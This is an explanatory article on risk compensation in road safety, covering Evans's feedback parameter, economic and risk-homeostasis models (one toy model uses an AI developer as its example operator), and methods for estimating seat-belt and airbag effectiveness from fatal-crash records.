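# Measuring whether a safety feature still helps once people change their behaviour

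## What a safety feature does and how people respond to it

A safety feature is a device, design or rule meant to prevent harm, such as a seat belt, a cycle helmet, a lower speed limit or a pill that blocks an infection. How much harm it prevents depends partly on the feature and partly on how people behave once they have it. A driver with better brakes may brake later, and someone taking a preventive drug may drop other precautions. Researchers usually call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the gains from new car safety standards.

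The idea is older than either name. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks argued in a psychology journal that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the shorter stopping distance and keep the same relative margin as before. In 1949 the statistician Smeed accepted that there would nearly always be some tendency of this sort, but saw no reason why it should return the number of accidents to exactly its earlier level. Both passages appear at the start of Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter by the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans. Smeed's point is still the important one, because changes in behaviour may remove some of the safety gain and researchers have to measure how much.

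The engineering effect is the share of harm a feature would prevent if everyone went on behaving as before. If designers calculate that a new guardrail cuts the chance of dying by 10% for drivers who hit it, its engineering effect is 10% for those drivers. The behavioural response is any change in what people do because the feature exists, including how much they use the product. People may take more care or less. The net effect is the change in harm from the feature and the response combined.

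Elvik (2002), in *To what extent can theory account for the findings of road safety*, describes the engineering effect and the behavioural response as separate but linked causal chains, because the properties of the engineering effect make a response more or less likely. When a road is salted, for example, the engineering chain runs from less ice to better grip, shorter stopping distances and fewer accidents. The behavioural chain branches off when drivers notice the better grip and speed up. In *Assessing the validity of road safety evaluation studies by analysing causal chains*, Elvik used the links in the engineering chain to check a Norwegian evaluation of road salting, and concluded that it had overestimated the effect of salt on the accident rate.

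Exposure is how much people do the risky activity, for example how many miles they drive, and it is the denominator of a harm rate. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the feature. Hauer (1988), in *Research on the effect of road safety measures*, reduced all such research to two questions: how safe is the road or vehicle with the measure, and how safe would it have been without it? Researchers can observe the answer to the first, but Hauer wrote that they use experimental designs to guess the answer to the second.

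### How engineers estimate protection

Engineers can estimate the engineering effect before anyone buys the product. Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues did this in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) for cars that brake or steer by themselves when about to hit a cyclist or pedestrian.

Researchers took 1,943 real crashes from a German database that includes the paths of the car and the other person before impact. They reran each crash on a computer with a simulated braking system in the car. One version of the system avoided 409 of the 496 crashes in which a car turning right met a cyclist crossing from the right. It avoided only 48 of the 216 crashes in which something hid a crossing pedestrian from the driver. In the remaining crashes the car still hit the person, but more slowly.

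Next came the test track, where robots drove prototype cars at dummies. The cars avoided every collision. Kovaceva and colleagues then merged the two sets of results, counting each track test as heavily as two simulated crashes. For a car turning left at 15 km/h into the path of a cyclist from the left, the simulations gave a chance of about 65% of avoiding the crash (20 avoided, 11 not), and the single successful track test lifted it to about 67% (22 and 11). To get from crashes to injuries they multiplied, at each collision speed, the number of crashes by the risk of injury at that speed, and added up the products:

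expected injuries = sum over speeds of (crashes at that speed × risk of injury at that speed)

The braking system changes only the first factor. Across all the modelled crashes, deaths fell by an estimated 78% (range 70% to 85%).

The last step was to scale this to the European Union. If every car had the system and it always worked, the same version would save 693 cyclists and 1,147 pedestrians a year. But new equipment spreads slowly (airbags took ten years to reach 20% of cars), and some drivers switch it off. Kovaceva and colleagues therefore assumed that 20% of cars would have the system and that 82% of their drivers would leave it on, and multiplied the lives saved by 0.20 × 0.82 = 0.164. After this adjustment, three versions of the braking system would save between 264 and 317 lives a year.

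Whether drivers leave a system on is itself behaviour, and the share who do changes over time. In *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reported that drivers had switched off systems for keeping a car in its lane nearly half the time. By 2024, almost nine in ten drivers left them on, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*. These figures are unusually solid because researchers inspected cars directly. For the later figure, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, checked the settings of more than 2,000 cars brought to dealerships for service.

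When a safety feature spreads slowly through the fleet, its small early effect can be mistaken for a sign that drivers have changed their behaviour. Evans (2004), in *Measures to improve traffic safety*, considers a compulsory device that cuts a driver's risk of death by 10%. In its first year it prevents about 1% of driver deaths, because about 90% of the cars on the road predate it. Anyone who expected a 10% reduction would see a large shortfall, though no driver had behaved differently.

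The calculation by Kovaceva and colleagues assumes that people who have the system and leave it on drive as they would without it. The simulations contained no model of the driver. The researchers acknowledge this gap and note that in earlier work the choice of driver model had a large effect on estimates of this kind. The calculation also starts from a list of crashes that happened to cars without the system. If a driver comes to trust automatic braking and looks at a phone instead of the road, the extra crashes that follow are not on the list, so re-running the simulations cannot account for them.

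Better testing would not close the gap entirely. In another chapter of the 1991 book, also on the Science Serving Society website, Evans separates driver performance (what a driver can do) from driver behaviour (what the driver actually does). Laboratories, simulators and instrumented cars can measure performance. Evans held that they cannot measure behaviour, because the speed someone chooses on an ordinary day is not a skill.

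### Evans's feedback parameter

The 1991 chapter relates the two effects by a single number, f, the feedback parameter:

net effect = (1 + f) × engineering effect

To find f, divide the net effect by the engineering effect and subtract 1. If nobody changes their behaviour, f is 0 and the feature delivers what the engineers calculated. At −1 the response has wiped out the gain, and below −1 the feature does harm. The formula also covers changes that make things more dangerous on paper, such as a switch to lighter cars to save fuel, where the engineering effect is negative. Evans sorted 24 published findings of both kinds into five regions of f. Among the measures meant to improve safety were these:

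- f above 0, a larger gain than expected. After the United States imposed a 55 mph speed limit in 1974, there were signs that casualty rates also fell on roads that the change did not affect. Evans treats this as a possibility only, because much else changed in the same period.
- f close to 0, the gain as expected. Most drivers do not know that there are protective beams inside their car doors, so they have nothing to react to.
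- f between −1 and 0, a smaller gain than expected. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them, but not so much faster that they used up all the extra grip.
- f at −1, no gain. Researchers have often looked for a safety benefit from compulsory vehicle inspection and not found one. Evans adds that nobody can prove an effect to be nil, only that it is smaller than some amount.
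- f below −1, a backfire. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but even per pedestrian the number struck was about twice as high.

These placements are mostly judgements about the region, and Evans says that the evidence is generally too uncertain for a specific value. An experiment by Evans and Herman comes closer to giving one. Drivers waiting at a junction chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an approaching car. When the experimenters let the waiting car accelerate harder, this would have added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin, but the drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They gave up 74% of the gain, which would put f at −0.74 if the harm were measured in seconds of margin. The harm in question is crashes, though, and the value for crashes does not automatically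 follow from the value for margin.

Suppose a feature cuts injuries per mile by 40%, but drivers respond by taking risks that raise injuries per mile by 30%. The two changes multiply, so the injury rate falls to 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 of its old value. The net reduction is 22%, and f is 0.22 / 0.40 − 1 = −0.45, which means the drivers' response cancels a little under half of the gain. To cancel all of it, drivers would have to make their driving 67% riskier, since 0.6 × 1.67 is about 1.

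If the same drivers also cover 10% more miles because the car feels safer, total injuries fall only to 0.78 × 1.1 = 0.86 of the old figure, a reduction of about 14%. Injuries per mile are still 22% lower, at 0.78 of the old rate. Which figure is right depends on whether the question is about the risk of driving a mile or the total number of injuries.

Evans called the phenomenon "human behavior feedback" and objected to the term "risk compensation" for two reasons. "Compensation" covers only some of the responses, since people sometimes take more care. More seriously, the term assumes a cause before anyone has shown it, whereas Evans wrote that science ought "first to organize what is observed, and then to try to explain it". One of the chapter's cases illustrates the problem. Israeli engineers made green traffic lights blink for their last two or three seconds to warn drivers that yellow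 was coming, and crashes went up. Researchers who filmed the junctions concluded that the blinking put more pressure on drivers to decide and gave them more chances to get it wrong. The blinking could have had this effect without making anyone feel safer or want more risk. Boredom can also undermine a safety feature. IIHS warns that systems that steer and control speed continuously can bore drivers, who then stop paying attention.

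The complaint has since spread to medicine. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on drugs that people take to prevent HIV infection, questions whether risk compensation is a valid framework. It also distinguishes risk compensation from disinhibition, in which a person no longer cares about the risk, for example because they are drunk. The narrower term is still useful where the evidence supports it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* tests for compensation by checking whether people come nearer to someone in a mask. They do, but the study finds that the compensation is partial at best.

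### Why comparisons go wrong

To calculate f, researchers need the net effect, and for that they need Hauer's second answer, the counterfactual. In its place, they usually compare the same place before and after the feature is introduced, or people who have the feature with people who don't, but both comparisons can mislead.

Confounding occurs when something other than the feature differs between the two sides of the comparison and also affects harm. After Anambra State in Nigeria made motorcycle helmets compulsory, recorded motorcyclist deaths rose from 5 in two years to 18. The number of registered motorcycles also grew, but deaths per motorcycle still rose by 171%. Evans doubted that the law caused the increase, partly because much larger studies of helmet laws had found nothing like it and partly because the state may have become better at recording casualties. With so few deaths, chance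 could also explain the increase.

Randomisation is the standard solution. If a coin toss decides who gets the feature, the choice can't depend on the people or the roads, and in large groups the other differences even out. A Munich study randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. Researchers can seldom assign laws at random.

Self-selection bias arises when people who choose a feature differ from those who do not. Holders of an American sports-car racing licence were more skilled than most drivers, but they crashed more often on ordinary roads than similar drivers without the licence. Their skill may have made them bold, or bold drivers may have applied for the licence and would have crashed even more without the training. Both explanations fit the same crash rates but imply different values of f.

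Sample selection is a fault in the records that arises because the feature affects which cases get into them. For example, a file that contains only fatal crashes omits drivers whose seat belts saved them in crashes with no other deaths. The belt worked for these drivers, so a researcher who uses the file to compare belted with unbelted drivers has to correct for their absence.

Even a study that avoids all these faults measures only the net effect. Suppose a large randomised trial finds that a feature cut injuries by 22%. The feature could have had an engineering effect of 40% while drivers became 30% more dangerous, an engineering effect of 22% with no response from drivers, or an engineering effect of 50% while driving became 56% riskier. The injury counts would be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers must either record how people drove or use an engineering estimate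 from another source, and any error in that estimate causes an error in f. If the true engineering effect could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, then f could be anywhere from −0.27 to −0.56, even if the trial itself was perfect.

If a safety feature gives only a little protection, it can be unclear whether it helps or harms overall once people change their behaviour. Evans estimated that airbags reduce driver deaths by 10%, and a rise of only 11% in the risk drivers take would cancel that benefit. Because people greatly overestimate how well airbags protect them, Evans thought a small change in behaviour might be enough to reverse the benefit. Studies of what happens to people once a crash has occurred would still show a 10% reduction, because they measure only the engineering effect.

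The net effect is enough to decide whether to keep a feature where it is already in use, but not to predict how well it will work elsewhere. A feature that saved 22% on roads where drivers had little room to speed up may save less on an open motorway, and nobody can work out how much less from the trial result without also knowing how the drivers responded.

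## How large a response theory predicts

To apply a result from one set of roads to another, planners need to estimate how the new drivers will respond, and researchers have turned to theory for help. Economists treat the response as a trade-off, in which people give up part of their extra safety for something else they want. The psychologist Gerald Wilde compared it to a thermostat, with people adjusting their behaviour until risk returns to a level they have chosen. These theories predict quite different values of f.

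### Spending safety on speed

Peltzman published the economic model in 1975, and the economist Kip Viscusi extended it in 1984. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) applies it to airbags. In the model, drivers want safety, meaning a good chance of avoiding injury. They also want "driving intensity", which covers speeding, following closely, taking chances at junctions and anything else that makes a trip quicker or more enjoyable at some risk. Later work widened the term to include drunken driving and going out in dangerous weather, according to *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006).

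With an airbag, each extra bit of speed reduces a driver's safety by less than it did before. Drivers can carry on as before and keep the whole gain (f = 0), or drive a little harder and keep part of it. They can also speed up until they are exactly as likely to be hurt as before (f = −1), or speed up even more and end up less safe. Winston and colleagues rule out only a driver who slows down, by assuming that driving intensity is a normal good, meaning something people buy more of when their income rises.

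The driver's calculation shows why the model does not fix the sign of the net effect. Leaving out income and the price of the airbag, the driver chooses the speed s that maximises

V(s) − P(s) × L(s)

where V is the value of driving at that speed, P the probability of an accident with an injury and L the cost of the injury. The driver speeds up until one more mile per hour is worth just what it adds to the expected cost of injury. An airbag reduces L, so the best speed rises, but how far it rises depends on how quickly the driver loses interest in going faster still.

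Suppose the expected cost of injury grows with the square of speed, and an airbag cuts it by 40% at every speed. If each extra mile per hour is worth the same to the driver at any speed, the best speed and the expected cost of injury both rise by 67%. If doubling the speed halves the value of the next mile per hour, the driver goes 29% faster and the expected cost returns to its old level. If doubling the speed cuts that value to an eighth, the driver goes only 14% faster and the expected cost still falls by about 23%, so f is −0.44. All three drivers are rational and know the risks, and they differ only in how they value extra speed.

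Even the driver who goes 14% faster makes the road more dangerous for pedestrians, who have no airbag. If pedestrians' risk also grows with the square of speed, it rises by 29%. Peltzman reported a shift from driver deaths to pedestrian deaths after the American car safety standards of the 1960s.

The size of the response also depends on when the feature helps. Vrolix describes a version of the model in which a feature adds the same amount of safety at every speed. Driving faster then reduces safety by as much as it did before, so drivers who want more of both safety and speed will give up some of the added safety to go faster and keep the rest. Winston and colleagues instead assume that airbags help most at high driving intensity. Driving faster then reduces safety by less than it did before, which can lead to a full offset or a backfire. Other things equal, protection that works mainly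 when people behave dangerously should produce a larger response.

Evans doubted that drivers make any such calculation. In the 1991 chapter on the Science Serving Society website, Evans points out that people leaving work wait for slow lifts and walk slowly to their cars, so it is odd to suppose that they weigh seconds saved against the risk of death when driving. In a survey one August in Kuwait, 30% of car occupants had no destination and were driving around to keep cool in the air conditioning. If saving time were the only reason to accept risk, these people should hardly ever crash. Evans guessed that their risk was lower than other drivers', but not dramatically lower.

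This is a strong objection to models in which V counts only the time saved. Economists can answer it by letting V include pleasure, showing off or anything else, but then the model can fit almost any response after the fact and no longer predicts a particular one.

### When more safety means more disasters

A simpler model gives the exact size of the response. Its example is a company developing AI. How well the model fits such companies depends on how much fear of disaster holds them back. The algebra also applies to anyone operating something that might fail catastrophically.

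The operator chooses a level of activity C, given a level of safety S. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), so it falls as activity rises and falls more slowly when S is high. The payoff is zero after a disaster and C + k otherwise, where k measures how much better it is to do nothing at all than to suffer the disaster. The operator therefore maximises

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and cuts the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The operator stops where the two are equal, which gives C = S − k, or no activity at all if S is below k. Putting this back into the survival formula gives

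chance of survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If k is positive, so that doing nothing is better than disaster, this chance falls as S rises. The table uses k = 1. Its last two columns cap activity at 3, the most the operator would want even if there were no danger.

| Safety S | Activity, no limit | Chance of survival | Activity, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
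| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

When S doubles from 2 to 4, each unit of activity becomes half as dangerous, but the operator triples the amount of activity. The chance of disaster would have fallen from 39% to 22% if activity had stayed at 1, but it rises to 53%, which makes f about −1.8. The operator is not making a mistake, because the payoffs have changed. At S = 2 the operator has as much to lose from doing nothing as from giving up the activity (k and C are both 1), while at S = 4 most of the payoff comes from the activity itself, so the operator accepts more danger to get it.

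Once activity reaches its limit, the operator can't increase it in response to extra safety, so the full benefit of any further improvement goes to survival and f is 0. As safety improves, the chance of survival therefore falls at first and then recovers. In the example, it returns to 0.61 only when S reaches 6.

Aircraft have been through both halves of the curve. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, nobody would travel in them, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Once flying was safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight. Airlines had little reason to offset those improvements by flying more recklessly, because doing so would only make tickets slightly cheaper and save passengers a few minutes. Racing drivers have a much stronger reason to trade safety for speed, since going slightly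 faster can win the race.

Real limits are less strict than the one in the table. Making planes 1% safer probably leads to a bit more flying or a bit less care, though much less than 1%. The model's survival chances are also far lower than people accept in ordinary life, because its operator can always gain more by doing more. The numbers show that a safety feature can backfire even when people act rationally, but not how often this happens.

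An operator who thinks the system is twice as safe as it is will choose C = 2S − k, which lowers the chance of survival at S = 2 from 0.61 to 0.22. Raising S to 4 lowers it further, to 0.17. In this case the mistake increases the danger but doesn't change the direction in which extra safety moves it.

### Risk homeostasis

If k is 0, the operator in the model sets C equal to S, and the chance of survival is 0.37 however safe the system becomes. Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis predicts the same lack of improvement for people in general. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) explains that, in this theory, people have a target level of risk, which they accept in return for the benefits of risky behaviour. They adjust their behaviour to bring the risk they perceive to this target, and accidents affect that perception after a delay. The delay can make the accident rate fluctuate,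 as a slow boiler makes the temperature of a house fluctuate. According to the theory, though, the average rate changes only if the target does, just as the average temperature changes only if someone resets the thermostat.

The encyclopaedia gives the example of a cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette. If smokers limit their smoking only out of concern for their health, they would smoke twice as many and run the same risk as before. Fewer people would quit and more would start, so deaths from smoking would rise. People would then drop other unhealthy habits, and total deaths from lifestyle would stay about the same.

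In Wilde's theory, the number of accidents per hour of driving stays constant. If a better road lets drivers go 25% faster at the same risk per hour, their risk per mile falls by 20%. A researcher would then find some benefit from the road by counting accidents per mile but none by counting accidents per hour, and both results would be consistent with the theory.

Wilde's best-known evidence is Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply and immediately, then returned to their earlier levels over about a year. In a published debate with Robertson and Pless, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde repeats his explanation that drivers were more careful until they learned that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. The episode is good evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but much weaker evidence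 that they aim for a fixed level of risk, because drivers would also have relaxed if they had only been getting used to the new side of the road.

In an experiment reported in *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes gave drivers in a simulator ways to offset a change in risk within the driving task, and some of their behaviours overcompensated. Hoyes counts this as support for Wilde. But the theory predicts that overall risk returns to its target level, so overcompensation in some behaviours fits only if other behaviours offset the excess.

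Evans thought the data had refuted the theory. In most of the 24 findings in the 1991 chapter, f is not −1. Deaths per mile on one class of American rural road were more than nine times those on urban interstates, so interstate drivers would have to travel about nine times as fast for the risk per hour to be equal. Drivers also know that junctions are more dangerous than the road between them, yet they cannot make the two equally safe, just as a pilot cannot make landing as safe as cruising.

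The other main complaint is that the theory can't be tested. Vrolix notes that it doesn't explain how people arrive at their target or how anyone could measure it. Masliah (2018), in *A Primer on Risk Compensation*, reports Elvik's point that defenders of the theory can explain an unchanged number of accidents by saying the target stayed the same, and a drop in accidents by saying the target fell.

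Wilde replied to much of this criticism. He argued in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis* (1986) that the data in seven cases Evans had brought against the theory were either compatible with it or in error. Wilde also held that the target level of risk can move, for instance by falling when unemployment is high, and that making one stretch of road safer may shift crashes to another. The claim about shifting crashes can be tested, but the claim about a moving target is open to Elvik's objection unless someone measures the target without using accident counts.

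In practice, the theory implies that rewards for safe behaviour should work where better equipment fails. The encyclopaedia cites a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace accident prevention, in which incentives and recognition generally did better than engineering improvements. This does not show that engineering improvements achieve nothing. The encyclopaedia also acknowledges that incentive schemes lead people to hide minor accidents, which would make the schemes look more effective than they are.

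These objections do not rule out a milder form of Wilde's idea. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes risk compensation, which concerns the actual chance of harm, from risk homeostasis, which concerns the risk people feel, whether or not it is connected to the actual chance. Evans allowed that drivers might keep some inner feeling constant, so that someone wearing a belt on a motorway today feels about as safe as a driver on a country road did in 1920. If so, a safety feature loses most of its benefit when people feel the full improvement, and keeps its benefit when they feel no improvement.

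### Which features draw a response

Hedlund set out four conditions for risk compensation in a lecture published in 2000, and Vrolix lists them. If any one is missing, people are unlikely to respond.

The first condition is that road users notice the change. Drivers can feel better brakes and studded tyres every time they use them, so Hedlund would expect a response to both. Evans knew of no measurable response to a change that road users could not see, such as door beams.

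Next, the feature must affect the person, either by physically changing the task, as an uncomfortable motorcycle helmet or improved brakes do, or by making them feel safer. A driver who knows about an airbag but feels no safer for it has no reason to drive differently. Researchers studying beliefs therefore need to distinguish awareness of a feature from feeling protected by it.

People also need a motive to change their behaviour. Extra grip is useful to someone who is late for work or enjoys cornering, but much less useful to someone driving around Kuwait to keep cool.

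Finally, people need enough control over their own behaviour to change it. Car drivers usually have plenty, because the police enforce most traffic laws only loosely. Where rules or equipment tightly restrict behaviour, as a speed limiter does on a lorry, Hedlund's condition implies that the safety gain should last, at least for speed, though the driver may still follow more closely or pay less attention.

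These conditions can rule a response out, but they do not give its size. Elvik's hypotheses, which Vrolix summarises, say that the response should be greater when the engineering effect is greater, and when people were already careful about the same danger. For example, drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up when engineers widen it. In New South Wales, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, car speeds were 3.2 km/h higher for every 30 cm of extra lane width.

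Elvik also expected people to respond more to features that prevent accidents, such as antilock brakes, than to features that only make accidents less harmful, such as airbags. The economic model in its simplest form doesn't predict this difference, because it multiplies P by L, so a 40% cut in either has the same effect on the best speed. But a driver who crashes with an airbag still has to pay for repairs, while better brakes reduce the chance of both injury and a repair bill. Evans also offers a psychological reason, which is that people react more to how likely something unpleasant is than to how bad it would be. This is why a probable $20 fine slows drivers more than a remote chance of death.

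Seat belts are a useful test of the distinction between preventing crashes and softening them, because they are highly visible but reduce only the harm from a crash. Evans put f for compulsory belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2, which means almost no response and possibly slightly more care. Vrolix lists many researchers who interpret the evidence on belt laws the other way, so the distinction is better as a starting guess than as a rule.

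### What to measure

Winston and colleagues write the driver's response as a pair of equations, one for how the feature and speed affect accidents and one for how the feature affects speed. Together they give

net effect = direct effect of the feature + (effect of the feature on speed × effect of speed on harm)

The direct effect is the engineering effect, and dividing the term in brackets by it gives f. If speed is the main thing that changes, an evaluator can therefore estimate f by recording speed before and after the feature arrives, without waiting for enough injuries to count. Winston and colleagues could not get speed data, and they rejected traffic tickets as a proxy because police enforcement is uneven and aggressive drivers buy radar detectors or contest tickets in court.

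Measuring speed will not be enough if people respond by using the product more. The operator in the model became safer per unit of activity at every step, but still had more disasters until activity reached its limit. Evaluators need to record exposure separately, and it helps to know how much more people would do if they felt no danger. They should also ask users what they think the feature does, count harm to people outside the car, and keep recording until users have had time to learn how safe they really are, which took about a year in Sweden.

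If an evaluator takes the engineering effect from another source, any error in it carries over into the estimate of f. Around 1980 the American road safety agency estimated that the first airbags would cut the probability of death by up to 40%. Evans's estimate was 10%. If deaths actually fell by 10%, a researcher using the agency's upper figure would calculate f as −0.75 and conclude that changes in driving had cancelled most of the benefit. With Evans's figure, f would be 0, implying that drivers had not changed their behaviour.

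## Estimating protection when only fatal crashes are recorded

Most estimates of how well seat belts and air bags protect people come from records of real crashes. The main American file, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), has covered nearly every fatal crash in the country since 1975 and lists the age, seat, belt use and injuries of the people involved. Because a crash enters the file only if somebody died, the file has a sample selection problem. It includes nearly every crash in which a belted person died, but it includes crashes in which a belt saved its wearer only if someone else died.

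Levitt and Porter (1999) report in *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness* that only 0.5% of the crashes known to American police are fatal, and that almost 90% of those kill just one person. The extreme case is a driver alone in a car that hits a tree. FARS, the US database of fatal crashes, includes such a crash only if the driver died, so 100% of these drivers in it died, young or old, as Evans (2001) points out in *Age and Fatality Risk from Similar Severity Impacts*. The same is true of belted and unbelted drivers, so these crashes cannot show how well belts protect drivers.

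Fatal crashes between two cars do give an estimate of how much a belt protects, but the estimate is wrong. Suppose 1,000 unbelted and 1,000 belted drivers each collide with another car whose driver is alone and unbelted, and all the crashes are equally violent. An unbelted driver has a 20% chance of dying, and a belt halves that risk.

| Outcome | Driver unbelted | Driver belted |
|---|---|---|
| Both drivers die | 40 | 20 |
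| Only this driver dies | 160 | 80 |
| Only the other driver dies | 160 | 180 |
| Nobody dies (not in the file) | 640 | 720 |
| Share of these drivers who die, all crashes | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Share of these drivers who die, crashes in the file | 200 of 360 (56%) | 100 of 280 (36%) |

Complete records would show that belts cut the risk of death by 50%. A researcher with only the fatal-crash file would compare death rates of 36% with belts and 56% without, and conclude that belts cut the risk by 36%. The belts saved 100 drivers, but 80 of their crashes are missing from the file because the other driver also survived.

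In real crashes the distortion is worse, because it takes a harder impact to kill someone wearing a belt, so the belted people in a file of fatal crashes were, on average, in more violent crashes than the unbelted people. Underestimating the engineering effect also hides part of any behavioural response.

Files that include non-fatal crashes still have this problem. People are more likely to report a crash to the police if someone is hurt, so a belt that prevents an injury can also keep the crash out of the records. The choice of crashes can even reverse the result. The University of Georgia's *More harm than good* reports that the statistician Mary Meyer found air bags were associated with a higher risk of death in a random sample of crashes, but with a significantly lower risk when she kept only crashes in which somebody died. Other statisticians have challenged her analysis because the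 data are uncertain and the results depend heavily on which factors the analyst adjusts for.

### Double pair comparison

In 1986, Evans published a method that doesn't need records of nonfatal crashes. It counts only deaths, because every death is recorded. Kahane (2000) works through an example in *Fatality Reduction by Safety Belts for Front-Seat Occupants*, written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency. The example covers cars from 1977 to 1985 that had a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died.

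In cars where neither the driver nor the passenger wore a belt, 16,503 drivers and 16,786 passengers died, a ratio of 0.983, so the two seats are about equally dangerous. In cars where only the driver wore a belt, 288 drivers and 589 passengers died, a ratio of 0.489. Dividing 0.489 by 0.983 gives 0.497, so a belt cut the driver's risk of death by about 50%.

Passenger deaths indicate how severe the crashes were. If belted drivers have milder crashes than unbelted drivers, fewer of their passengers die too, and the ratio of driver to passenger deaths hardly changes. The two people are in different seats, as Cummings, McKnight and Weiss note in *Matched-pair cohort methods in traffic crash research*, so Evans also needs cars in which neither person is belted. Kahane repeated the calculation with belted passengers as the comparison and again got 50%. Belts reduced front passengers' risk of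 death by less, about 41%, and the combined figure for the front seats was 48%. Evans's estimate, from slightly earlier data, was 41%.

The method assumes that a passenger's chance of dying does not depend on whatever the researcher is studying about the driver. This assumption can fail in a study of the driver's age, for example, because older drivers tend to carry older passengers, who are more likely to die in the same crash. Evans estimated that a man's risk of dying from the same impact rises by about 2.5% for each year of age after 20. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* applies the method to American data up to 2020 and finds that women between 20 and 40 are about 20% more likely to die than men of the same age in matched conditions. Researchers therefore sort the passengers by age, sex and belt use before comparing drivers.

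The method also assumes that a belt helps a driver with a passenger as much as it helps a driver alone. In a crash from the right, an unbelted driver may be thrown against the passenger instead of the far door, and the passenger cushions the impact. Evans estimates in *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Devices When Used* (Science Serving Society, 1991) that the resulting error is less than one percentage point.

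Misreported belt use causes a much larger error. Police can often see whether a dead person was wearing a belt, but they usually have to ask survivors, who may have already left the car. Once states made belts compulsory, unbelted survivors had a reason to lie. Kahane illustrates this with invented numbers. If 20 of 100 unbelted people and 11 of 100 belted people die, belts cut the risk of death by 45%. If 15 of the unbelted survivors claim to have worn belts, there will be 20 recorded deaths among 85 unbelted people and 11 among 115 belted people, and the reduction will appear to be 59%.

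Kahane's yearly estimates of belt effectiveness for cars centred on about 45% until 1984, then reached 61% in 1986, by which time nine of the ten most populous states had belt laws. They stayed near that level until 1999. The jump was sudden and affected old and new cars alike, whereas better belts would have spread gradually as people replaced their cars. NHTSA therefore multiplies the remaining risk in later data by 1.369, which lowers the estimate for 1986 to 1999 from 62% to 48%. After further adjustments for the mix of crashes, its estimates are 45% for cars and 60% for light trucks.

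The correction relies on the early figure being right, but recorders inside cars have since confirmed the over-reporting it is meant to remove. Kahane (2018), in *A Preliminary Comparison of Seat Belt Use Coded in Crash Databases*, compared police reports with data from devices that register whether the driver's belt is buckled at the moment of the crash. In 2002, belt use was 94% according to the police reports and 60% according to the recorders. Too few of the fatal crashes had recorder data for Kahane to calculate a new figure for lives saved.

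### Frontal crashes and careful drivers

Air bags protect people mainly in frontal crashes, so researchers have often estimated their effect by comparing frontal deaths with deaths in other crashes. Suppose that cars without air bags have 60 frontal deaths for every 40 other deaths, a ratio of 1.5, and cars with air bags have 48 for every 40, a ratio of 1.2. The second ratio is 20% lower, and the researcher attributes the difference to the air bags. Studies of this kind have put the reduction in frontal deaths at 20% to 35%.

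The calculation is valid only if air bags have no effect on deaths in non-frontal crashes and drivers with and without air bags have the same mix of crashes. Levitt and Porter argue that the mix differs because the drivers with air bags in their data were generally more careful. Careful drivers are more likely to be hit by another car than to run into one, so they have fewer frontal crashes.

They checked the objection by comparing other groups of drivers in the same way. The ratio of frontal to non-frontal crashes was 72% lower for sober drivers than for drinking drivers, 28% lower for women than for men, and 25% lower for people wearing belts. Being sober does not cushion anyone against a steering wheel, so the 72% must reflect the kinds of crash that sober drivers have. A method that finds a protective effect of this size for sobriety cannot safely credit a 30% difference to air bags.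 Applied to Levitt and Porter's own crashes, it gave air bags a 42% reduction in deaths in direct frontal crashes. (They call the frontal comparison "double pair comparison" too, but Evans's method does not use the direction of the crash.)

### Keeping only crashes that killed someone in the other vehicle

Levitt and Porter solved the selection problem by restricting the sample further, to people in crashes where someone in the other vehicle died. That death puts the crash in the file even if the person under study survives, so the person's inclusion no longer depends on whether a belt saved them.

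The invented table shows why this works. The other driver died in 200 of the crashes involving unbelted drivers and in 200 of those involving belted drivers. In these crashes, 40 unbelted drivers (20%) and 20 belted drivers (10%) died, which gives the correct answer that belts reduce the risk of death by 50%. In the real file, each person's chance of dying fell from 100% in crashes involving one person to 27% in crashes involving five, solely because the file includes only fatal crashes. When Levitt and Porter required a death in a different vehicle, the chance was about 7% however many people were involved.

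They then used a regression to allow for other differences between people and crashes:

chance of death = baseline + β × belt + recorded characteristics + crash severity + unexplained remainder

Here β is the change in the chance of death when a person wears a belt. The belt's effectiveness is the size of β divided by the chance of death without a belt. For cars in direct frontal crashes, a belt lowered the chance of death by 13 percentage points, from about 26%, so its effectiveness was 50%. Nobody records crash severity, which includes the exact speed, the angle of impact and the distance to a hospital, so the method needs two assumptions about it.

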